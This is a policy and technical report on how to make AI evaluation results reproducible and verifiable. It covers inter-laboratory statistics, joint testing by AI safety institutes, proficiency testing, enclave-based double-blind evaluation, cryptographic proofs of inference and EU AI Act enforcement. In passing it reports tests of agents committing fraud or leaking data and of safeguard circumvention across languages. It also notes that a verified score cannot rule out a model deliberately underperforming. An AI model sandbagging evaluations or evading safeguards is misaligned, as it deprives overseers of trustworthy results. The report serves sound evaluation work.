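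Formal standards are better suited to things that change slowly, such as definitions, record-keeping and statistical methods. Government institutes can update the rest more often. Defenders of the present process can reply that consultation takes time, and that a standard written in a hurry by a small group may suit only that group. The warning from JTC 21's members supports this, but four years would still be too long for rules about scaffolds or token budgets, which evaluators revise every few months.

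Access also costs money. ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page Part 2, and a tester must buy 29119-2 and 29119-3 as well. Sales help fund the standards bodies. The price is trivial for a large AI company but matters more to students, small evaluators and members of the public who want to check whether a company has followed the rules. NIST and the Network publish their guidance for free.

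The Commission's proposal would give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law, following rulings by the European Court of Justice. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The free access would not automatically extend to ISO/IEC documents such as the 42119 series.

Critics also worry that companies have too much influence over the drafting. Countries vote on the standards, but experts write the text, and large companies can most easily pay people to attend years of meetings. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include major technology companies, says that "standards are made by those in the room". It reports that Parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is now helping to write Part 8, on what makes a benchmark useful.

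This is a limited conflict of interest. MLCommons develops its benchmarks openly, and companies often know more than anyone else about how their models work. Trade unions also take part in JTC 21, and the public can comment on its drafts. But outsiders have trouble judging how much influence each group has. A complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for greater openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

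These documents describe a process and set few measurable requirements, which is the most serious problem for a regulator comparing two results. Limiting such requirements is reasonable because a fixed number, such as a token budget, soon goes out of date.

However, a requirement can be measurable without naming a budget. A standard could require a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than five points either side of the score. For a model that is right half the time, that takes about 385 questions with one attempt each. The standard could also require testers to keep raising the budget until doubling it adds less than two points to the score, or to report that the score was still rising when they stopped.

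SC 42 could test such rules before the final vote by asking several laboratories to apply the draft to the same model. ISO 5725 already provides a method for measuring how closely their results agree. A precise test method would also give accreditation bodies something definite to check when they assess a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for competence in testing.

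## Joint tests by several laboratories

Laboratories that test food, steel or drinking water usually check how closely their results agree by running a joint test, in which each laboratory tests the same item several times. The organiser then splits the spread of results into variation within laboratories and variation between them. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), part of the ISO 5725 series, describes the basic method.

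In the design BSI summarises, each laboratory makes several independent measurements of the same sample under repeatability conditions. All laboratories make the same number of measurements, and they may test samples at several levels, such as water with low and high concentrations of lead. An AI version could test a weak model and a strong one.

### The ISO 5725 calculation

The organiser starts with three numbers:

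- *n*, the number of runs at each laboratory
- *s_r*, the repeatability standard deviation, which is how much one laboratory's runs vary
- *s_x̄*, the standard deviation of the laboratories' averages

Even identical laboratories would get slightly different averages, because each average comes from a limited number of runs. The first formula removes that part and leaves the between-laboratory standard deviation, *s_L*. The second adds the variation within laboratories back in, to give the reproducibility standard deviation, *s_R*:

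*s_L*² = *s_x̄*² − *s_r*² / *n*

*s_R*² = *s_L*² + *s_r*²

Two single runs at the same laboratory should differ by more than the repeatability limit, 2.8 × *s_r*, only about one time in twenty. The equivalent for single runs at two different laboratories is the reproducibility limit, 2.8 × *s_R*. The factor of 2.8 is 1.96 multiplied by the square root of 2. The 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and the square root of 2 because both results vary.

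In an invented example, four laboratories each run the same evaluation five times on the same model. Their average scores are 61%, 64%, 58% and 65%, and the standard deviation of each laboratory's five scores is 1.5 points.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | (61 + 64 + 58 + 65) / 4 | 62 |
| *s_x̄*² | (1 + 4 + 16 + 9) / 3 | 10 |
| *s_L*² | 10 − 2.25 / 5 | 9.55 |
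| *s_R*² | 9.55 + 2.25 | 11.8 |
| Repeatability limit | 2.8 × 1.5 | 4.2 points |
| Reproducibility limit | 2.8 × 3.44 | 9.6 points |

If two institutes each run this evaluation once and their scores differ by six points, the difference is well within the 9.6-point limit and does not suggest that either made a mistake or tested the wrong version of the model. A six-point difference between two runs at the same institute would exceed the 4.2-point limit, and the institute should check whether something had changed.

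Repeating the test barely helps. The limit is still 8.9 points for two averages of five runs each, because repetition reduces only the variation within a laboratory. Testing both models at one institute is a better way to compare them. If the institute's set-up raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount, a six-point gap between single runs of two models probably reflects a real difference on that test.

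The same reasoning applies to a legal threshold. ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1981) points out that unavoidable random error alone can make a result differ from a specified value. In the example, a laboratory's five-run average would have to be about six points from the threshold before a regulator could rule out ordinary variation.

Four laboratories are too few to estimate these limits precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.6-point limit runs from roughly 6 to 33 points. If ten laboratories, one for each member of the Network, had produced the same spread, the interval would be about 7 to 17 points.

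ISO intends the method for standardised procedures that several laboratories already use regularly, and few AI evaluations meet that condition. ISO also assumes that results roughly follow a normal distribution. Scores close to 0% or 100% do not, because they can vary much further in one direction than in the other.

### The Network's exercises

The Network has run three joint exercises, and two of its members ran a fourth on their own.

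| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | school mathematics, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; the languages test only by the US |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
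| Agents, July 2025: hacking | two unnamed open models | Cybench and InterCode | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Singapore and Korea, June 2026 | three agents | 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks | both institutes |

### The pilot of November 2024

Only the pilot's published results allow even a rough calculation of the spread between institutes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives separate scores for two benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. Its F1 score measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones.

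| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical. The scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. The institutes then shared code and logs and traced the gap to how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed for reasoning. The model's error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of its apparent mistakes there had come from the set-up.

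On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American team asked for reasoning, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. It scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. The gap shows how much the prompt mattered, but not how closely the institutes would have agreed if they had used the same one.

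With one result per laboratory, the formulas reduce to *s_R* = *s_x̄*, which estimates the total spread but cannot separate variation within laboratories from variation between them. The standard deviation of the three GSM8K scores was 3.4 points before the correction and 0.9 after, which would give reproducibility limits of about 9.5 and 2.4 points. These limits are only rough indications because they come from just three laboratories.

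The published margins of error do not measure the missing *s_r*, the variation between one laboratory's runs. On GSM8K, they instead match the uncertainty expected from a benchmark of 1,319 questions.

The smaller limit is also too optimistic for laboratories that work separately, because these three had read one another's logs and fixed the differences they found. When a regulator receives reports from two evaluators who have never compared code, those reports are more like the three laboratories' results before the fixes.

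### The language tests

The second exercise examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

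*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran tests in all ten languages on its Moonshot software. Japan repeated the Japanese test and Australia the Mandarin test, using the same settings but running the models slightly differently, to measure the effect of that difference. The report's executive summary and methodological findings give no figure for this effect. Even with such figures, each repeated test would compare only two laboratories.

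Singapore also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results "sufficiently consistent". The main results come from one run per language.

The human graders were another source of variation. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The grader model's verdicts differed from theirs on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. A common cause was that the grader model often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

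Each institute marked its own languages, so a gap between two languages may partly reflect differences in how strictly the institutes marked. Local law also affected the marking. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt used T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright infringement, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

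Several institutes could mark the same sample of answers to separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the languages. In the next exercise, Australia, Japan and Korea partly did this by checking Singapore's marking of the English results.

### The tests of agents

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report two sets of agent tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In the first, Singapore tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The better of the two models behaved safely on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14% to 35%. The institutes' staff had to mark about 2,800 agent runs. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two grader models' marks differed from the staff's on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average.

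France and Korea ran variations instead of exact repeats. France used a different model and changed the grader's instructions, while Korea varied the temperature and model size. These runs helped the Network understand the settings, but any difference from Singapore's results could come from the new settings or from the laboratory.

The hacking tests came closer to the ISO design. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran them with two other members, the UK and Australia. The institutes first ran a baseline with identical settings on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. They allowed ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings.

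If all three ran the complete baseline, their scores from each round of attempts would be enough to apply both formulas. Readers cannot do the calculation because the main report gives results by model, benchmark and setting but not by institute. The Network could fix this with little effort by publishing the baseline scores it already has.

The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In the invented example above, going from five runs to ten would lower the variance of a laboratory's average only from 10 to about 9.8. An organiser with money for more runs would do better to recruit another laboratory.

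Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task that both models failed ten times out of ten, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. An institute with a different network connection might have got a different score. Another task told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py". This mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail and would lower every institute's score.

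The report is also inconsistent about temperature. In its detailed analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F barely changed, but its conclusions reverse the two, and UK AISI's summary repeats the reversal. The detailed analysis is probably right, since it shows Model E's average InterCode score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Outsiders cannot rerun the test to check because the Network did not name the models.

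### Two separately built environments

No Network-wide exercise appears to have followed in 2026, while members worked on their written guidance. Singapore and Korea ran a smaller exercise, which Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The agents handled ordinary requests, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund, in systems that contained sensitive data. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

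The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the main features of the agent scaffold and marking criteria. Each then built its own test environment to see whether differences between the environments affected the findings. Both used a language model to play the human user. In Korea's version, the agent had to call the simulated user as a tool, while in Singapore's, the scaffold alternated between the agent and the simulated user.

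A finding that holds in both environments is less likely to be an artifact of one institute's software. If the findings differ, the cause could be the simulated user, the tools or the grader, and two laboratories are too few to tell which.

The scoring rules can make an agent look safer in one environment only because it is less capable there. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, and a safety criterion counted only if the agent got far enough for it to apply. For example, a criterion about leaking a password in an email does not apply if the agent never sends the email. Suppose an agent reaches all ten safety criteria in one environment and meets seven, for a score of 70%. In the other, it breaks down early, reaches four and meets them all, for a score of 100%. Baek and colleagues therefore also record how often criteria did not apply.

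### British and American tests of unreleased models

The British and American institutes have cooperated most closely on testing unreleased models. They jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 later that year. For Claude, the institutes used separate hacking tasks, which covered a wider range of tasks than running one set twice but left no way to check how closely their results agree.

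A small shared set of tasks would solve this problem. Each institute could keep most of its tasks private and contribute a few that both would run, several times each, on the same version of the model. With only two institutes, testing one model would reveal little about how much their scores normally differ. After about ten models, they would know whether one institute consistently got higher scores and by how much.

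CAISI now has wide access to unreleased models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which followed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

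Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Both help CAISI find out what a model can do but make its results harder for others to reproduce. The announcement does not mention joint testing with other countries.

Specialists from across the US government can take part in these evaluations, so CAISI could ask two or three agencies to run the same classified test separately and compare their scores, without showing the tasks to outsiders. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), which may increase the need for such checks.

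### Proficiency testing

ISO 5725 sets out how to measure how well a test method works across laboratories. Proficiency testing uses a similar design to check whether an individual laboratory carries out its tests properly. An organiser regularly sends the same sample to many laboratories, which test it in their usual way and report their results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run these schemes, and accreditation bodies commonly take the results into account.

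The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, its best estimate of the right answer, usually by means of a z-score:

*z* = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation allowed by the scheme

By convention, a *z* between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 on either side of zero is a warning, and one further from zero than 3 requires the laboratory to investigate. Suppose an organiser sets an assigned value of 63% for the four laboratories in the earlier example and allows a standard deviation of 2 points. The laboratories that scored 61%, 64% and 65% would pass, with z-scores of −1, 0.5 and 1. The one that scored 58% would have a z-score of −2.5 and receive a warning.

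Singapore plans to certify private AI testing firms, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. A certificate would be more meaningful if the firms also had to show regularly that they could get the right result on a model whose results are already known.

A joint testing scheme would first need a reference model that does not change. A commercial service is a poor choice because its provider can update or withdraw it. An open model is better because the organiser can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which lets every laboratory check that it has the same file. The model should be capable enough to require the scaffolds and token budgets that evaluators use in real work, but it does not have to be the most advanced available. When the organiser replaces the model, laboratories should test the old and new ones in the same round to show whether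 a change in results comes from the model.

The laboratories would also need agreed tasks. If the organiser reused a public benchmark, a laboratory could look up the expected score and adjust its set-up until its own score matched. New tasks for each round would prevent this, and repeating a few secret ones would allow results to be compared between rounds.

Setting the assigned value is harder than in chemistry, where an organiser can add a known amount of lead to water, because there is no way to give a model a known level of hacking ability. The organiser could use the average result from several expert laboratories, but a laboratory that scored 68% because it found a better prompt would then have a z-score of 2.5 and receive a warning, even though its work was better.

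One solution is to test different skills separately:

- **Scoring:** every laboratory marks the same saved logs, in which the organiser already knows which attempts succeeded, failed or cheated.
- **Running a fixed protocol:** every laboratory uses the same prompts, scaffold and budget, and the organiser calculates a z-score.
- **Elicitation:** every laboratory gets the same time and budget to find the model's best performance, and the organiser compares its result with the highest valid score anyone achieved.

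The scoring exercise would cost the least to start with because nobody would have to run a model. It would also have a correct answer. Grader models often disagreed with people in the Network's exercises, which suggests that the scoring exercise is needed.

Computing costs should be manageable. Five runs of UK AISI's hacking tests would cost each laboratory about $5,000, or about $50,000 for ten laboratories. Staff time would probably cost more. In the pilot, experts from three institutes met every week to coordinate a few simple benchmarks, and people had to mark thousands of runs in the first part of the agent exercise.

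In other fields, laboratories usually pay a fee to take part in joint tests. Small evaluators might struggle to afford the fee, and AI developers would have a conflict of interest if they paid for a scheme that judged the organisations testing their models. Governments could cover the fixed costs and charge evaluators only for their own runs.

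## Reproducing results when tests or models are confidential

To repeat a test, a second laboratory needs the tasks, the code and the model, but there are good reasons to keep each private. Published tasks end up in training data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and later work showing that leakage inflates scores more in larger models. Some tasks, such as questions about making a virus more infectious, contain knowledge that could do harm. The model may be unreleased, and its developer may have altered or withdrawn it by the time anyone disputes a result.

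Repeating a secret test also makes it less secret. An evaluator who uses a developer's ordinary service sends the developer every prompt in readable form. If ten laboratories each ran the same private test on models from five companies, they would hand over all the prompts fifty times. Contracts and promises not to log prompts reduce the risk, but the evaluator still has to trust that no copy ends up in later training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of giving outsiders access protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

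The developer could instead give evaluators the model's weights, but the weights are among the developer's most valuable assets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

### Central testing on withheld data

One answer is to bring the secret tasks and the models to a neutral party. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes the procedure in the programme's road map:

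1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it.
2. A developer submits a model that works with NIST's interface.
3. NIST tests the models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows.
4. NIST publishes each model's name and score, with the dataset, the metric and the uncertainty.

The data provider learns how leading models do on its task, and the developer learns how its model compares with others. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

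According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every system submitted. This makes selective reporting harder. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best one.

The first three tests all use images. By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered a single model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1":

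| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Result, lower is better (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | read measurements from a tiny electronic device | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | judge whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety | decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

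The genome score is the average of two error rates, one for wrongly accepting variants and one for wrongly rejecting them. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than chance.

Like HELM, AITE makes models comparable because one party tests them all, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests to reproduce the results. If a dataset's answer key has errors, they will affect every model's score, and only NIST or the data provider can find them. NIST could reduce this dependence on itself and the data provider by letting a second institute run some of the tests, or by publishing datasets after retiring them.

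The programme also offers little so far to a regulator of dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary, none of the three subjects concerns misuse, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but has set no dates for the later phases.

### Disclosure in tiers

A developer that keeps its test can still publish part of the record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*:

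| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the public | general method, models tested, a redacted example question, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, how the testers improved the model's performance |
| 3 | the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | ways to exploit a particular model, private datasets |

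For public benchmarks, the Forum wants developers to publish methods and results in full, which would let anyone with access to the model try to repeat the test. For private tests, outsiders would lack the questions and most elicitation details. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation details in the first tier, but not enough of them agreed. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation. That would help a regulator judge how hard a developer had tried, but it would not give a second laboratory enough information to repeat the work.

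The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense for regulation, because a wrong claim leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. There is also less to hide if the claim is correct. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. Public reports would then be most detailed about the safest models, so outsiders would learn least about how to test for real danger.

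The public has to trust the developer's account of everything above the first tier. Even members of the trusted network depend on the developer to decide who belongs and what they receive. The Forum does suggest that information about a vulnerability could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Releasing old test questions after a similar delay would let outsiders check past results, though not for questions that remain hazardous.

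### Giving the full record to an outside party

A regulator can ask for the tasks, code and logs in confidence, and the EU has a provision for releasing evaluation material securely to its AI Office. A private auditor could do the same work as the regulator. Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier models and develop standards for those audits. The alternative is to accept the developer's word, which justifies very little confidence, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

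With the full record, a reviewer can look for broken tasks, read the agent's actions and rescore the answers. A small sample often reveals widespread errors. If a developer has marked 50 of 500 attempts wrongly, a reviewer who rescores 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

Rescoring the logs cannot show whether they are complete or which model produced them. A hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, partly solves this. If the developer gives the regulator hashes of the tasks, code and weights before testing, the regulator can later confirm that the tasks and code it receives are the originals. But a reviewer who can use the model only through the developer's service cannot hash the weights, so has to trust that the service is running the stated model. The developer also has to trust the reviewer not to leak confidential material.

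### Secure hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. The chip uses secret numbers built in by its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software in the enclave, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote party confirm what software will handle its data before sending any.

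Trask and colleagues use an enclave for what they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and its own code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret lines if software confirms that they call only approved functions, which cannot send data out of the enclave.
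5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first use of double-blind evaluation on a company's private model in August. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore used its own private prompts about harmful content. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software used to manage the process, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. In a 2024 trial, UK AISI and Anthropic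 had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

The evaluators still had to trust Google. An enclave keeps its contents secret from the cloud company unless that company colludes with the chip manufacturer. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and owned the model, but was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that the evaluators could not inspect all of it. A neutral cloud company and an independent verifier would remove some of this dependence. NIST is working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

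Trask and colleagues, who include staff of all the organisations involved, published no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the model's results in the enclave with its results in ordinary use.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public record, in which the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Users can later have an enclave confirm that the model they are using is the one that was scored. A regulator could use this to check whether the developer had released the model it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such checks were one to four years away.

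Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small Llama model. Their enclave worked only with ordinary processors (CPUs), so they had to compress the model:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| CPU without enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

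The protected test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test. Using CPUs instead of the GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled that. The compressed model also scored 7.5 points lower than the original, so a signed result for one would not be good evidence of how the other performs.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which add far less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of models with the protection on and off on the same machine. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of their speed, while those running standard software lost 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured neither security nor the time needed to start an enclave and check its attestation. In Trask and colleagues' experience, legal agreements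 and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

Enclaves can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks, including some that read secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. Running the same test on chips from different manufacturers would make the score more trustworthy, because an attacker would have to falsify the result on all of them. But the weights and questions would be less safe, because breaking into any one enclave would expose them.

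### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone confirm the result of a calculation without seeing its private inputs or trusting a chip manufacturer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for a language model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. Software then rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers. The developer runs the model, records every intermediate value and produces a proof that all the equations hold.

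Methods such as the sumcheck protocol keep the check short. Suppose the developer claims that a sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) has a certain value. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must give a matching answer, which halves the number of terms left to check. After 30 rounds only one term remains, and a false claim would almost certainly have led to a contradiction by then.

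Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of a 2,048-token prompt took 803 seconds. At that rate, a test with 500 prompts of that length would take one GPU more than four and a half days, not counting the model's answers. Proving is quickly getting faster, and one company reports proving the output of Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, at 53 tokens per second. Even at that speed, proving a single 50-million-token attempt at one of UK AISI's hacking tasks would take about 11 days. The proof would cover the model's calculations, but the tester would need other evidence that the simulated computer system had worked properly.

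*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the calculation. The developer commits to the value of every unit in the neural network. The verifier picks one output unit at random and recalculates its value from the units that feed into it, then repeats this with one of those units, and so on back to the input. The verifier follows a whole path because two models often differ only in their later layers, so checks on isolated units could miss that one model had been substituted for another.

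In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, this method caught substitutions of very different models. It can't be relied on to catch a slightly altered model, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. It would suit a regulator that already has confidential access but lacks the computing power to repeat the whole test.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle a dispute when two servers report different outputs from the same model. The servers compare their records at the midpoint of the calculation, then repeatedly halve the section containing the first difference until they reach a single step that a referee can check. A calculation with a trillion steps would need about 40 comparisons. The method requires at least one server to be honest. Both must also use deterministic software, because otherwise rounding differences would look like cheating.

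### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can confirm that a particular model, test and scoring program produced a particular score. It does not show that the test was a good one, that faulty marking did not inflate the score, that the token budget was large enough, or that the model did not deliberately underperform. Secrecy during the test also cannot undo an earlier leak, so it was important that AVERI used prompts no model had seen.

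Strict secrecy can hide faults in an evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases only one overall result, which would not reveal broken tasks like those researchers found by reading τ-bench logs. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff could decrypt and judge the responses themselves. A regulator should likewise insist that at least one independent party can read the full logs.

A regulator could expose selective reporting by requiring the enclave to log every run publicly, including those that failed or stopped early.

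### Keeping old models available

A regulator may question a result months after the test, when the developer has already replaced the model. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of those it deploys for "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025, quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories, but that outsiders still needed a practical way to use the old models.

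A developer can stop offering a model while keeping its weights. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic gives 5 January 2026 as that model's retirement date and acknowledges that retiring models limits research. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Fable 5 will remain available until at least 9 June 2027 and Claude Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but until then nobody outside the company can rerun a test on a retired model without its help.

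The commitment may also not cover the version that matters most in a dispute, which is the one that was tested. Government institutes often test a model before its release, and the developer may train it further afterwards. The wording does not clearly cover the tested version if the developer neither released it nor used it widely itself.

A regulator could close these gaps by requiring developers to keep every model version that they or an outside evaluator put through an official safety test. Developers would also have to keep the software that ran the model, its settings and its safeguards, because the same weights can give different scores in a different set-up. The regulator could check that the stored weights were the ones tested by comparing their hash with one recorded at the time of the test.

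Keeping old models available for reruns need not cost much. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in line with their number, but a regulator would need an old model only for an occasional rerun. The developer could store the model's files and restore it within an agreed number of days. For models with downloadable weights, the regulator can keep its own copy.

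## Using evaluation results in enforcement

In the European Union, a test result can now lead to a model being withdrawn from the market. The Commission's AI Office started enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Few other governments have such powers, and hardly any law defines a failing result.

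### The EU's powers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act does not name any protocols, and no harmonised standard for these models exists yet. The requirements to be standardised and to be state of the art can also conflict, because a protocol becomes standard after many laboratories have used it for some time, and by then better methods may exist. For example, a developer that kept to last year's agreed token budget might be using a standard protocol that was no longer state of the art.

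Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself when a developer's documents are not enough to judge its compliance with the Act, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for every kind of access that the developer's own staff have, including access to the weights. Most third-party evaluators get far less access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer does not see the test questions.

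The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, for example by breaking a rule, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a measure the Commission requested. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is not an offence in itself.

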